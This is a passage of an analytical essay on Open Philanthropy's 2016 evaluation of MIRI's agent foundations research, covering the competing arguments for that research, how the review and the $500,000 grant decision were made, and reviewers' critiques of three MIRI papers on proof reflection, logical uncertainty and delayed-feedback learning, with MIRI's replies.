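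MIRI needed to be right about both. People could do without the theory if they could align a poorly understood system with other methods. The theory also had to change what developers built, or it might describe a kind of AI that didn't exist. Soares acknowledged further disagreements about whether MIRI's particular approach could produce such a change, and how well MIRI was carrying it out.

Large neural networks have since become the basis of the most capable AI systems, so the change Soares hoped for has not happened. This counts against his optimism about the second question, but it is much weaker evidence about the first, since he had always expected that people could build powerful systems without understanding them.

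### Yudkowsky on simple results

Before the reviews began, Open Philanthropy saw excerpts from an email in which Yudkowsky used the example of an AI's off switch to explain what he thought progress would look like. At the earliest stage, people joke that it might be dangerous to be the one holding the switch. Some then realise that designing a system with no reason to cause or prevent the switch's use is an unsolved technical problem. Later someone might solve it for a system with unlimited computing power, and much later for a real system.

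Stuart Armstrong had proposed a solution called utility indifference, and MIRI found that the original version failed completely. Yudkowsky still counted this as a lot of progress, because anyone who had seen the proposal and its flaw would know not to build a system without solving the problem. He thought much of the practical benefit came from getting more people to realize this, which didn't take complicated mathematics.

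He expected the techniques that eventually worked to have "very simple cores" that took about three paragraphs to explain. He thought a reviewer who hadn't spent years on the problem would believe they could have come up with the idea themselves. If MIRI's current solution to a problem looked hard, he took that as a sign that its researchers were "flailing around". His example was Pearl's work on causation, where the central concept is simple though many of the proofs about it are not.

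Yudkowsky wrote this before the reviews, so it wasn't an excuse made after the fact. The email gave Open Philanthropy a good reason not to judge the work by the difficulty of its proofs. But trivial ideas also look simple, and he gives outsiders no quick way to tell them from important ones.

### Four different arguments

People who defended HRAD did not always have the same argument in mind, and neither did its critics. Rice and Manheim separated four:

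| Argument | What the research would provide | Who had made it |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some knowledge that is useful for AI safety | Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory |
| Deconfusion | Clearer concepts of agency and reasoning, with or without a precise theory | Yudkowsky, Soares and others at MIRI |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build an aligned system from the ground up | Abram Demski of MIRI, who thought such a theory possible but did not necessarily claim to be working towards it |
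| Prediction | A theory that predicts roughly how any given AI system will behave | John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher outside MIRI |

Incidental utility is the easiest to defend, because it doesn't claim that HRAD is better than other safety research. It could still be wrong if the research does more to speed up AI than to make it safe. Dai gave this worry as a reason for stopping his own work on decision theory. One of MIRI's own examples supports his worry. Soares noted in the 2015 essay that the founders of DeepMind had cited Shane Legg's theoretical thesis as one of four signs that it was time to start building general AI.

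The other three arguments are much more ambitious. They all imply that HRAD is the most important kind of safety research and that alignment is hopeless without it. Anyone who accepts one of them must therefore believe that research on making machine learning safe is unlikely to succeed by itself. Without that premise, HRAD might still deserve some funding, but there would be no special reason to prioritize it.

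The deconfusion argument for agent foundations research requires the least of the mathematics. Demski did not believe there was one true theory of rationality to find, but he thought safety work was fairly hopeless while people were so confused about what they called agency and intelligence. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubted that clearer but imprecise ideas would help enough. A theory of ideal reasoning has to be applied first to machine learning and then to a particular advanced system, and he thought an imprecise theory could remain useful through only one such step. Richard Ngo objected that research in machine learning or cognitive psychology might reduce the confusion just as well.

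Precise specification requires an exact theory of good reasoning to exist and be usable in practice. Paul Christiano suspected that the details of good reasoning were messy, in which case such a theory may not exist. Dewey doubted that developers could apply one to real systems.

Prediction is even more demanding than precise specification, because it has to work for every system, including those that nobody designed to be understandable, and not just for one advanced system that people understand well enough to trust. Rice's theorem, a general result in computer science, shows that no procedure can correctly decide any nontrivial question about the behaviour of all possible programs. Wentworth wanted a looser kind of prediction. He compared it to statistical mechanics, which lets physicists make useful predictions about large collections of particles without calculating what each one does.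 Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had argued for HRAD on these grounds, although some critics seemed to think that MIRI held this view.

Most of what Soares and Yudkowsky wrote fits the deconfusion argument, and Rice and Manheim quote Yudkowsky's email as an example of it. But Soares also hoped to change which kind of AI came first, and clearer concepts would not have been enough for that. Developers would also have needed a workable alternative to the systems they were already building. This brings his argument much closer to precise specification, which depends on stronger premises.

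## How the 2016 review was run and what the funder concluded

Open Philanthropy tried to assess MIRI's research mainly by having experts read individual papers closely. MIRI sent the funder five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. At Open Philanthropy's request, MIRI favoured work by newer staff. A large grant would have paid for more researchers, and the funder wanted to know whether another new hire was likely to contribute anything valuable.

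*Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, was the only paper on reflective reasoning. HOL is a logic that computer proof systems use, and the paper presents a way for such a system to draw conclusions from its own proofs. The other four results dealt with logical uncertainty. *Inductive Coherence* gives a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that respects the logical relations between them. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* is about predicting the results of computations when the answers take longer and longer to arrive. Vadim Kosoy's *Optimal Predictors* was still an unpublished draft. Nobody had yet written up the last result, logical induction, which was MIRI's new method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and revising them over time.

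MIRI had a slightly different set of five results in mind. In an email to Nick Beckstead before the reviews, Soares said that he had counted *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence* as one result and had also included a paper on a problem in game theory.

### Who reviewed what

Two of the four technical advisers reviewed each of the first four papers, and Open Philanthropy also sent these papers to external reviewers. It did not send out the logical induction result, because there was no paper and MIRI had asked for confidentiality. Instead, MIRI presented the result to Daniel Dewey and Paul Christiano, who wrote reviews of it.

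| Result | External reviews | Internal reviews | Reviews published |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection* | 1 | 2 | All 3 |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 2 | 2 | None |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 2 | 2 | 2 external, 1 internal |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 2 | 2 | 2 external, 1 internal |
| Logical induction | None | 2 (Dewey and Christiano) | None |

The external reviews in the table add up to seven, although Open Philanthropy said that it had commissioned eight external reviewers.

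Open Philanthropy published every external review of the three finished papers, without the reviewers' names, in *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). Three of the four advisers also let it publish their reviews anonymously. Outsiders could therefore read 9 of the 17 reviews, but no reviews of two of the five results, one of which MIRI thought was the most impressive.

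Open Philanthropy also held back most of its own reasoning. In its account of the grant, which MIRI's staff read before publication, it gave only "high-level takeaways" about the agenda and promised the details later. Dewey gave some of them in a 2017 essay.

### What the reviewers had to judge

Beckstead's email to MIRI shows that he gave the two groups different jobs. He wanted the external reviewers to judge whether the papers' arguments were reasonable, how new and difficult the results were, and whether the results improved understanding of how a system reasons when it can't work out every consequence of what it knows. He did not want them to judge whether the work would reduce the risk from AI.

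Beckstead wanted the technical advisers to answer that question. He also wanted them to say how much progress the results made on MIRI's own agenda, whatever they thought of the agenda.

The questionnaires followed the same division. Open Philanthropy asked external reviewers to rate difficulty and gave them two sample answers, an easy one in which a graduate student in the reviewer's department could make comparable progress in about a month, and a hard one in which only a few people in the field could do so in six months. The advisers could skip the questions on novelty and difficulty. The most important part of their form was about significance, and covered whether the paper addressed a real obstacle to safe AI, how far it got, and whether another approach would do better. They also had to say how the work might prove relevant or irrelevant to the safety of future machine learning systems,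 and how promising it looked compared with other safety research.

The eight academics could assess whether MIRI was producing good computer science, but the judgement that its agenda would do little to make AI safer came from the advisers and Open Philanthropy's own staff.

When MIRI (2016) announced the grant, it listed the advisers as Christopher Olah of Google Brain, Dario Amodei of OpenAI, Christiano of UC Berkeley and Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford. All four had just co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper about preventing accidents in machine learning systems, so they were already working on a different approach from MIRI's. In May 2016 Karnofsky had described Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt as close friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism. He considered them at the cutting edge of machine learning, but warned that they were relatively junior and not a representative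 sample of researchers. He was explaining his reliance on them for forecasts about AI, but the warning applies equally to their reviews of MIRI.

Dewey's 100 hours of study were separate from the paper reviews. He concentrated on whether the agenda was relevant to making advanced AI safer, and talked to MIRI's staff many times. When all the reviews were in, he, Beckstead, Karnofsky and the technical advisers spent a day discussing the quality and relevance of the research. Beckstead also asked MIRI about its management, staffing and budget.

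Before any results came back, Beckstead asked MIRI to predict them, and invited it to propose a better test if it thought the exercise was a waste of time. MIRI thought neither group was likely to be impressed without far more discussion than the reviewers had time for, whether or not MIRI had made real progress. If MIRI was right, the funder could learn very little from unenthusiastic reviews. Open Philanthropy reported the prediction but saw no compelling alternative beyond what it was already doing, such as talking at length to MIRI's staff and to other safety researchers.

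### The verdict

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress on the agent foundations agenda, and that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risks from advanced AI, compared with other research Open Philanthropy would consider supporting.

Open Philanthropy called its view of the agenda's potential "particularly tentative". Some of its advisers thought that versions of MIRI's research direction could be very valuable if someone pursued them effectively, and its staff were not confident that they fully understood the research. Open Philanthropy was also comparing the agenda with other uses of grant money, so it could rate the agenda below them without concluding that it had no value.

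The advisers generally did not believe that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial for reducing the risk. Some thought a solution would help, but that it would be hard to make progress towards one. The advisers agreed much more strongly that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning produced transformative AI within the next 20 years.

The 20-year period ends in 2036. Karnofsky would have counted AI as transformative if, for example, it could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, without human help and at about the same cost as human workers, even if it could not match people at everything.

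The advisers said only that MIRI's work was especially unlikely to be useful in this case. They did not predict that the case would occur, or say that the work would be useful if transformative AI came later or by another route. Karnofsky's estimate of at least a 10% chance covered transformative AI developed by any method, but he also said this possibility was an important reason for giving AI such a high priority. MIRI's agenda therefore looked weakest in a future that Open Philanthropy particularly wanted to prepare for.

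None of this applied to MIRI's machine learning agenda. MIRI had announced it only in May 2016, and there was too little work on it for a thorough review.

On progress, both groups of reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive" overall. Open Philanthropy called the Fallenstein and Kumar paper a notable exception, and said Kosoy's draft had received very mixed reviews. MIRI described the reviews as "generally negative".

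### The graduate student comparison

Open Philanthropy also asked its technical advisers how much work the papers represented in total. It summed up the conversation by saying that the papers were about what one might expect from an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student in one to three years. The advisers thought "unsupervised" was important, because a student with a supervisor would have got substantially more done in the same time.

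The comparison is harsh, since the four written papers had seven authors in total and MIRI spent $1.65 million in 2015. But it covered only the work under review. MIRI published other papers in the same period, including the one on game theory from Soares's list, so the comparison can't be used to estimate MIRI's output per researcher or per dollar.

It was also Open Philanthropy's summary of a conversation with its own advisers, in which the external reviewers took no part. Open Philanthropy did not say whether the total included logical induction. Of the four advisers, only Christiano had seen that result, so the others could hardly have given it much weight.

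### Why $500,000

The larger grant Open Philanthropy considered was about $1.5 million a year, probably for two years. It would have closed much of MIRI's funding gap and paid for four to six more full-time researchers. Soares had said he would stop putting extra time into fundraising if MIRI could spend $3–4 million a year and keep two years of funding in reserve.

Open Philanthropy turned this option down mainly because it had doubts about the agent foundations agenda. A year later, Open Philanthropy (2017) gave two further reasons: it had found the technical quality of the work hard to evaluate, and it had worried that a large grant would look like a stronger endorsement than it intended, because it had made few other grants in the field.

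The $500,000 grant was large for MIRI, which expected to raise between $1.6 million and $2 million in 2016 without it. It added a quarter to a third to the year's expected income, and MIRI said it was the largest grant it had ever received. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Good Ventures' public record of the grant, dates the award to August 2016. MIRI announced it on 6 September.

Open Philanthropy decided to make a grant at all partly because its verdict might be wrong. MIRI had worked on the problem for years while hardly anyone else did, and it was difficult to find people clearly qualified to assess the results. Open Philanthropy noticed that Christiano, who had thought about these questions for longer than the other advisers, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. It suggested that he might understand the alignment problem more deeply and see better how the research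 could help. This is a reason to be cautious about the other advisers' scepticism, though Christiano had also collaborated with MIRI, which could explain some of his optimism. If the research was better than it looked, a grant could do a great deal of good, because traditional funders were less likely to pay for it than for most other safety research.

Open Philanthropy also wanted more people in the field and a wider range of approaches. It thought MIRI would bring in technical researchers who cared about safety, mostly without drawing them away from places where they might do more good, such as the top AI labs. It found MIRI unusually pessimistic about the chance of a catastrophic accident and the difficulty of building general safety measures. It saw this pessimism as an advantage, because someone ought to be studying how the standard approaches could go wrong.

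Open Philanthropy also thought the research might improve. MIRI had done technical research full-time only since 2013, and most of its researchers were fairly recent hires. MIRI considered logical induction more impressive than its earlier work, and Open Philanthropy thought it might come to rate the machine learning agenda more highly than agent foundations.

The remaining reasons had little to do with the papers. MIRI had been writing about the alignment problem publicly and in depth since at least 2001, and the advisers and grantmakers generally agreed that it deserved some support for this. It had also helped other researchers and organisations get started, including the Center for Applied Rationality. MIRI shared Open Philanthropy's values and was ready to spend more money on the problem immediately.

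Part of the grant also compensated MIRI for taking part in the review. GiveWell gave "participation grants" to charities that went through its evaluations. According to Open Philanthropy (2017), GiveWell offered $100,000 in 2015 to a charity that completed the first round, agreed to a published write-up and looked promising enough for the second. MIRI's senior staff had put several times the usual effort into their review, and Open Philanthropy expected to ask for much more of their time. On GiveWell's scale, that could account for a few hundred thousand dollars. Open Philanthropy gave no figure for this part of the grant and said only that it would not justify the whole sum.

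Open Philanthropy said it found the amount hard to choose, and that one could make a case for anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year. It picked $500,000 a year as the figure that would best signal its attitude. It expected to give similar amounts to strong academic researchers in the field, though not to the very strongest. It did not think MIRI's research alone was worth as much as theirs, but said MIRI's other contributions made up a good part of the difference. The size of the grant is therefore a poor guide to what Open Philanthropy thought of MIRI's research.

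### Reservations and conditions for renewal

Open Philanthropy's main reservation was that it remained unconvinced of the value of MIRI's core work, even after a great deal of effort to understand the case for it. It was not sure that the machine learning agenda would be better, since MIRI might have less of an advantage in work closer to ordinary machine learning. Open Philanthropy's staff also had an intuition that safety research works best in close contact with the most advanced machine learning, and MIRI had little such contact.

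Open Philanthropy also criticised how MIRI dealt with other people. It thought that MIRI often communicated in "relatively idiosyncratic and undiplomatic ways", and that this had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem, or reluctant to work on it in case others associated them with MIRI. It also referred to unprofessional behaviour by MIRI's staff, without giving examples, and thought there could be more harm of this kind. Open Philanthropy credited MIRI with drawing attention to the alignment problem but blamed it for putting off some of the people best placed to work on it. These opposing effects make the value of MIRI's early advocacy harder to estimate.

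Open Philanthropy said there was a strong chance it would renew the grant after a year. It thought most of its questions would take longer to answer, and that steady support would help MIRI plan.

The harder test was to come after two years, when Open Philanthropy expected to reassess MIRI in more depth. To renew the grant at that point, it would probably need at least one of the following:

- a stronger case for the relevance of the agent foundations research, and one that was easier to evaluate;
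- impressive results from the machine learning agenda;
- some new benefit from MIRI's work in another area.

Elsewhere in the same document, Open Philanthropy set a stricter condition. It said it was unlikely to keep renewing its support two or three years later without a stronger case that MIRI's research was valuable, so other benefits alone would not be enough. In 2017, before the two-year reassessment was due, it renewed and increased the grant.

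## What reviewers said about three papers and how MIRI answered

The nine public reviews of the three finished papers vary more than Open Philanthropy's summary suggests. The reviewers thought the first paper was technically impressive and were lukewarm about the second. One reviewer thought a competent graduate student could reproduce the third in a day or two. Soares replied in 24 numbered comments, but Open Philanthropy had decided on the grant before he drafted them, so they can't have affected its size.

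### *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*

*Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) gives the example of an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with a new version. An obvious safeguard is to install a new version only if it comes with a proof that it will never overwrite the file. If the new version can also replace itself, perhaps under different rules, the proof has to cover its successors too.

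The old system then needs to infer that the new version is safe from the fact that there is a proof that it is safe. Logicians call a rule that goes from "*S* is provable" to "*S* is true" a reflection principle. A consistent system can't prove this principle about its own proofs. To see why, take *S* to be the false statement 0 = 1. The rule becomes "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1". Since 0 does not equal 1, this amounts to saying that the system never proves 0 = 1. A system that proved this would be proving its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

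However, a stronger system can prove the rule about a weaker one. Fallenstein and Kumar used a copy of HOL described inside HOL, and added to the outer HOL the assumption that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. This is roughly an infinite size too large to reach by the usual ways of building bigger sets from smaller ones. A set of that size lets the outer HOL construct a mathematical universe in which the inner HOL's statements are true or false. Kumar and others had already shown that whatever the inner HOL proves is true in every such universe. The new software proves that a statement means the same thing in the inner HOL as in the outer one, so the outer HOL can accept the inner one's conclusions.

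That works only once, because the extra assumption isn't available in the inner HOL. To repeat the step, Fallenstein and Kumar assumed a series of these enormous sets, each inside a larger one. Assuming *n* + 1 of them in HOL justifies trusting proofs that assume only *n*.

The operating system installs a new version only with a proof that, for every number *t*, a tower of *t* sets guarantees safe behaviour through *t* further updates. Suppose someone assumes a tower of five sets and wants to show that the current version is safe through five updates. They need to show that whatever version it installs next is safe through four more. That version's proof establishes this from four sets, and five sets are enough to trust a proof that assumes four. The same argument applies to that version, with four and three in place of five and four.

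Every version has to meet the same requirement, so the standard doesn't weaken with each generation the way it does when each successor must have weaker axioms. But this requires assuming at the start that towers of every finite height exist. The usual axioms of mathematics don't imply this, though set theorists do study assumptions that would.

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that Fallenstein wanted working software because theory alone might mislead researchers about where the engineering difficulties were. The two did run into problems that weren't obvious from the theory. The most important came from polymorphism, the HOL feature that lets one definition apply to many types of object.

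#### The reviews

The external review was by far the most favourable of the nine. As far as the reviewer knew, this was the first system to support an arbitrarily deep tower of such reasoning in a general-purpose proof assistant. Others had already used inaccessible cardinals to let a system check proofs much like its own, but the reviewer thought the link to self-updating software and the first concrete machinery for the tower were new, and called the results "an important milestone".

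The reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. The project needed a level of skill in both metamathematics and programming that is rare in either field. For one of those 20, the programming would take well under a year, though the design decisions were harder to predict. The estimate shows that the work was difficult, but it is little evidence of the work's value. The reviewer noted that universities could train a few more such people every year but mostly taught more fashionable subjects.

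The reviewer also pointed out that Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried their method on any actual self-updating program, so it might fail at scale in unpredictable ways. Nor did they seem to have built a working proof checker inside HOL, which a program would need to check the proofs that came with its updates. The reviewer wanted the next project to centre on one real piece of software, with benefits that expert programmers could understand even if they had never used a proof assistant.

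Both technical advisers also respected the work. One called it a meaningful step forward, and the other said it looked like the most impressive MIRI work they knew of. Neither thought practical AI was likely to encounter the problem.

The first adviser expected that a system reasoning with probabilities could judge its own reliability from the same kinds of evidence that people use, and so would have no trouble with Gödel's theorem. The adviser also thought developers would probably train systems to reason well and test whether they did, but warned that anyone who thought the answer was obvious had probably not engaged with MIRI's argument. The adviser found the work's assumptions somewhat less plausible than those behind other safety research, but its relevance much clearer if they held, and therefore rated it "fairly typical" of proposed safety research.

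The second adviser rated it "less promising than usual". The adviser expected future systems to use mostly rules of thumb and turn to logic only when it helped. AI based on theorem-proving would probably arrive much later, if at all, so the problem was less urgent. There also seemed to be easier solutions, such as the extra axioms that cover any fixed number of generations, or a modular system that improves one module at a time.

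#### MIRI's reply

In his comments on the reviews, Soares agreed with the external reviewer about the gaps. Kumar was leading a follow-up project, but progress was slow because HOL needed more development. Soares also agreed with most of the first adviser's doubts. He told the second adviser that MIRI had tried the modular approach and quickly found that it didn't help.

Soares said MIRI wanted to test its ideas in code and to encourage developers of verification software to make tools for self-modifying systems. He thought they might not make such tools otherwise, and that the tools could help with safety-critical parts of an advanced AI system.

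This partly answers the advisers, because a tool of that kind could be useful even if the AI as a whole doesn't reason by proof. But developers would still have to prove something important about the system, and the first adviser thought they most likely couldn't.

### *Inductive Coherence*

*Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) starts with the standard requirements for probabilities over mathematical statements. The probabilities are *coherent* if every theorem has probability 1 and the probabilities of two mutually exclusive statements add up to the probability that one or the other is true.

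Coherence is too strict for a reasoner with limited time, for the same reason standard probability theory is. A step-by-step record of a program's run proves what the program prints, so coherence requires the reasoner to be certain of the output before anyone has run the program. Garrabrant and colleagues describe coherence as the knowledge a reasoner could reach by thinking forever.

In 2012 Abram Demski proposed a program that keeps revising its probabilities and only has to become coherent in the limit. This requirement is too lax, because the program could assign a theorem any probability until it found the proof and then switch to 1. Its estimates before then could be useless.

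Inductive coherence is a compromise. It applies to lists of statements that some program can write out quickly, meaning that the time to produce the *n*th statement grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*. The reasoner works in rounds and considers the *n*th statement in round *n*. As *n* grows:

- the probability of a contradiction must approach 0;
- if each statement on a list provably implies the next, their probabilities must settle on some value;
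- if there are three lists, and for every *n* it is provable that exactly one of the three *n*th statements is true, their probabilities must approach a total of 1.

The third condition matters most. Suppose *A* and *B* are the *n*th statements on two lists, and the two are provably equivalent for every *n*. Exactly one of *A*, not-*A* and a contradiction is true, so their probabilities approach a total of 1 as *n* grows. The same goes for *B*, not-*A* and a contradiction. The two totals differ only in the probabilities of *A* and *B*, so the difference between those probabilities must approach 0. The reasoner comes to treat *A* and *B* as equally likely, even if the proofs of their equivalence quickly become too long for it to find.

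The paper includes an algorithm that achieves this. It picks programs at random, with short ones more likely, and treats each program's output as a list of claims. It accepts the claims if they seem consistent with those it has already accepted, and otherwise discards the program. A statement's probability is the chance that this process accepts it.

In round *n*, the algorithm runs its programs for 2^*n* steps and looks for contradictions with proofs up to 2^*n* symbols long. There are roughly 2^(2^*n*) possible proofs of that length, so the running time is double-exponential. In round 10, even a two-symbol alphabet would allow 2^1024 strings of the maximum length, a number with 309 digits.

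#### The reviews

One external reviewer didn't find the results "particularly interesting" and gave five reasons. The first was that nobody had explained why these conditions were the right ones. For example, the reviewer asked why anyone should care about a list of statements in which each implies the next. The second was that the paper didn't discuss running time. The reviewer also saw no obvious way to include prior beliefs, and questioned whether the probabilities meant anything for statements that the axioms neither prove nor refute.

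The remaining objection was that someone who used the probability from an early round to make a decision would have no way to know how close it was to its final value. The reviewer strongly suspected, correctly, that no program could work this out in general. If a program could, it could keep running rounds until the probabilities were close enough, and so calculate coherent probabilities to any accuracy. But Garrabrant and colleagues point out that no program can compute a coherent distribution.

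This reviewer had also glanced at two or three other MIRI papers, and called the people who wrote them "smart guys" with "no real computer science sensibilities". But the reviewer was enthusiastic about the general area, and was also working on decisions under limited computing power.

The other external reviewer was "not extremely impressed" by the work and thought its importance was largely subjective. They wanted natural examples in which the new algorithm gave sensible probabilities and earlier ones didn't. They also thought an algorithm that searched through all possible proofs was likely to become unmanageable before it produced anything reasonable.

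The technical adviser found the paper much better written than the average conference submission, but doubted that it had much to do with safety. A system could miss some patterns and still be safe, provided it was suitably unsure about what it couldn't prove. An inductively coherent system with limited computing time could also be dangerous, because the definition allows it to be wrongly certain of something it hasn't proved, as long as more computing time would correct the mistake, and the system might act before then.

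The adviser preferred research like the work on Q-learning, a popular method for teaching a system which actions lead to rewards. Researchers had found that Q-learning systematically overestimates how good a situation is, and had developed a version called double Q-learning to fix this. The adviser conceded that they might have misjudged the mathematical result.

#### MIRI's reply

Soares agreed that the lack of natural examples was a weakness and gave an example. The usual axioms of arithmetic include infinitely many axioms of induction. Some earlier methods treated these as independent, so the probability that all of them were true was zero. A reasoner that starts from such probabilities can't take the axioms as given and work out what follows. The new algorithm gives a positive probability to the axioms all being true together, because a single short program can list them all.

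Soares disagreed that the running time was a serious fault. MIRI was generalising theories of ideal reasoning such as Solomonoff's, which no computer can carry out. He wrote that in this context "doubly exponential" mainly meant "computable", which was progress.

That answer is fair if the aim is to define good reasoning. It is less satisfying as an account of reasoning under limited resources, because the definition limits how many rounds the reasoner may take to notice a pattern but not how long each round may last. The algorithm could take longer to estimate a program's output than running the program would take.

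Soares did not directly answer the objection about systems that stop and act, so it still stands as a criticism of what the paper could guarantee. He mainly disputed whether the paper needed to guarantee anything of that kind yet. He said that MIRI was using simple models to fill the most basic gaps in people's understanding, and was not aiming for perfect reasoning. He also agreed that work like double Q-learning was worthwhile, but thought machine learning researchers would do it without MIRI.

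### *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*

The third paper, *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016), is about learning from experience which mathematical predictions to trust. A learner has to predict the results of a long series of computations. It can consult a collection of forecasters, and the goal is for it to eventually predict as well as the best of them. Large computations take longer to run, so the learner waits longer and longer for the answers.

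#### The coin example

The paper's central example shows how delays can mislead a learner. A fair coin decides the answer to the first prediction. A second coin decides the next 10 answers, a third the next 100, a fourth the next 1,000, and so on. Heads makes every answer in the batch 1, and tails makes them all 0. The learner sees the answers only at the end of each batch.

There are three forecasters. One always predicts 1, one always predicts 0, and one always predicts ½. Nobody can know a coin's result in advance, so the third is the best forecaster. Suppose the penalty for a prediction is the square of its error. If the first four coins come up tails, heads, tails and heads, the penalties are:

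| Batch size | Coin | Always 1 | Always 0 | Always ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tails | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 10 | Heads | 0 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 100 | Tails | 100 | 0 | 25 |
| 1,000 | Heads | 0 | 1,000 | 250 |
| **Total** | | **101** | **1,010** | **277.75** |

The first external reviewer asked why the authors had not used the exponentially weighted average forecaster, the simplest standard method. This method predicts a weighted average of the forecasters' predictions, and each forecaster's weight shrinks exponentially as its penalties grow.

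After four batches, "always 1" is 176.75 points ahead of "always ½". If each penalty point reduces a forecaster's weight by about 10%, "always 1" has roughly 47 million times the weight of "always ½", so the method predicts almost exactly 1 throughout the next batch, which has 10,000 predictions and depends on a new coin. The method would get almost no penalty for heads but nearly 10,000 points for tails, so its expected penalty is about 5,000, twice the 2,500 for "always ½".

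The method never recovers from this. Each batch is about nine times as large as all the earlier ones combined, so the latest coin alone determines which forecaster is in the lead. After heads the method confidently predicts 1, and after tails it confidently predicts 0. If the answers arrived immediately, the method would correct its prediction early in each batch. Because of the delay, it repeats the mistake until the batch is over.

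Soares said that the authors had designed the example to demonstrate exactly this failure. He added that a natural repair, letting the weights decay over time, also fails, and that this was the version the paper discussed explicitly. His answer to the reviewer's technical question was good, but the paper would have been clearer if it had also covered the simpler version.

The reviewer also pointed out that earlier researchers had already proved results for delays without a fixed limit. For example, *Online Learning with Adversarial Delays*, by Quanrud and Khashabi, shows that a method's regret (how much worse it does than the best forecaster in hindsight) is at most roughly the square root of the sum of the delays. In the case of the coins, the delays add up to about *N*²/2 after a batch of *N* predictions, and the square root of that is about 0.7*N*. Only about 1.1*N* predictions have been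 made by then, so the bound is too loose to force the average regret towards zero.

#### How the paper's algorithm avoids the trap

The paper's algorithm, EvOp, compares two forecasters only on predictions spaced so far apart that the answer to each arrives before the next one is due. With the coins, this means one prediction per batch. "Always ½" then gets a penalty of 0.25 every time, while "always 1" averages 0.5. Luck with one enormous batch no longer matters, and the better forecaster gradually builds up a lower total penalty than the other.

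The algorithm learns extremely slowly. After more than a million predictions, it would have finished only seven batches, giving it seven comparisons to learn from. The paper describes its own bounds on learning time this way: "To call these bounds 'weak' is an understatement."

The guarantee also depends on the strong assumption that the collection already contains a Bayes-optimal forecaster, which makes the best possible predictions from the information available. If it does, EvOp's predictions approach that forecaster's. If the best forecaster in the collection is merely good, EvOp is not guaranteed to learn to follow it.

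The second external reviewer questioned whether the example justified giving up the usual measures of success. The reviewer pointed out that "always ½" does better than either of the others on average over all possible coin flips, so it has no regret in that sense. This is right, and it weakens the paper's case for a new measure. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor compared forecasters on how the coins actually landed, and by that measure "always ½" is at least 0.15 points per prediction behind one of the others at the end of every batch. But the standard learning method fails on the example by either measure, so a different algorithm is still needed.

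#### The faults in the proof

Soares told Open Philanthropy in advance that he would be quite surprised if anyone found the paper's result incorrect. The first external reviewer wrote that the proofs had several problems and did not establish that the results were valid, but did not call the results incorrect. The reviewer suspected that the authors could fix the problems with considerable effort.

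The main problems were in Lemma 7, on which the central theorem depends. According to the lemma, when the algorithm compares a Bayes-optimal forecaster with its rivals, the Bayes-optimal one can never fall behind by chance by more than a limited amount. To prove this, the authors treated each comparison as a gamble whose expected result, given what was known beforehand, did not favour the rival.

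The reviewer objected that the proof's definition of "what was known beforehand" seemed to depend on the total number of comparisons. That number depends on future results, so it could reveal information about the gamble and change the expected result. The proof also used an inequality that holds for a fixed number of comparisons, although the number here was random. It assumed without justification that the steps formed a Markov chain, a sequence in which the next step depends only on the present one. The next lemma had similar mistakes.

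Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax". Jessica Taylor, a co-author, published a clarification, and she and her co-authors revised the paper. The revised version explains that anyone can tell from earlier observations alone when the next comparison will take place, so the timing reveals nothing about its result. It also calculates the probability of a large deficit separately for each fixed number of comparisons and adds the probabilities, much as the reviewer had suggested. Lemma 7 is now Lemma 1, and the statement of the main theorem is unchanged.

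#### How hard was it?

The two external reviewers gave very different estimates of how long someone else would need to get these results:

- The first thought that a junior professor or postdoctoral researcher with the right background could reproduce them in a couple of weeks, but would need another month or two to write a formally correct argument.
- The second thought any competent graduate student with mathematical maturity could derive the main results "in a day or two", because the algorithm was straightforward and the authors had ignored efficiency.

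The first estimate is more convincing because it includes time for a rigorous proof, which three researchers had just failed to write on their first attempt. The second reviewer also complained about hand-waving in the proofs, which makes it less plausible that a student could finish them in two days. Still, both reviewers thought the main ideas were simple.

Soares called the second review "quite good" and agreed with "pretty much all of it", including that the algorithm was easy to come up with and added little to existing knowledge. He told the first reviewer that the result wasn't very large but was less trivial than the review suggested, since EvOp could handle cases that defeat standard methods, like the coins.

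The technical adviser had a different explanation for why the result seemed easy. If one of the forecasters is Bayes-optimal, it predicts long computations as well as short ones. The learner can then find it by studying short computations, whose answers arrive soon. The adviser thought the paper had assumed away the hard part of the problem, which is explaining why success on short computations should carry over to long ones. Soares did not really dispute this. He said prediction in this setting was so difficult that getting any result depended partly on strong assumptions.

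The adviser was more sympathetic to the subject than to the paper. They called logical uncertainty a "very interesting topic" and considered it useful for safety to the extent that people can make a system safer when they understand it better. But to the adviser, MIRI seemed to try very hard to give a system the right set of possible models, whereas the adviser would assume that the models were wrong in some way and make the system robust to that. Soares agreed about the value of understanding, which he said was his main reason for doing the work, but he did not respond to the point about robustness.

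He also responded to several narrower objections:

| Objection | Soares's response |
|---|---|
| The authors should have used the existing framework for delayed feedback. | Partly accepted. Some of the differences mattered, but the notation was stranger than it needed to be because the authors "aren't natives to this subfield". |
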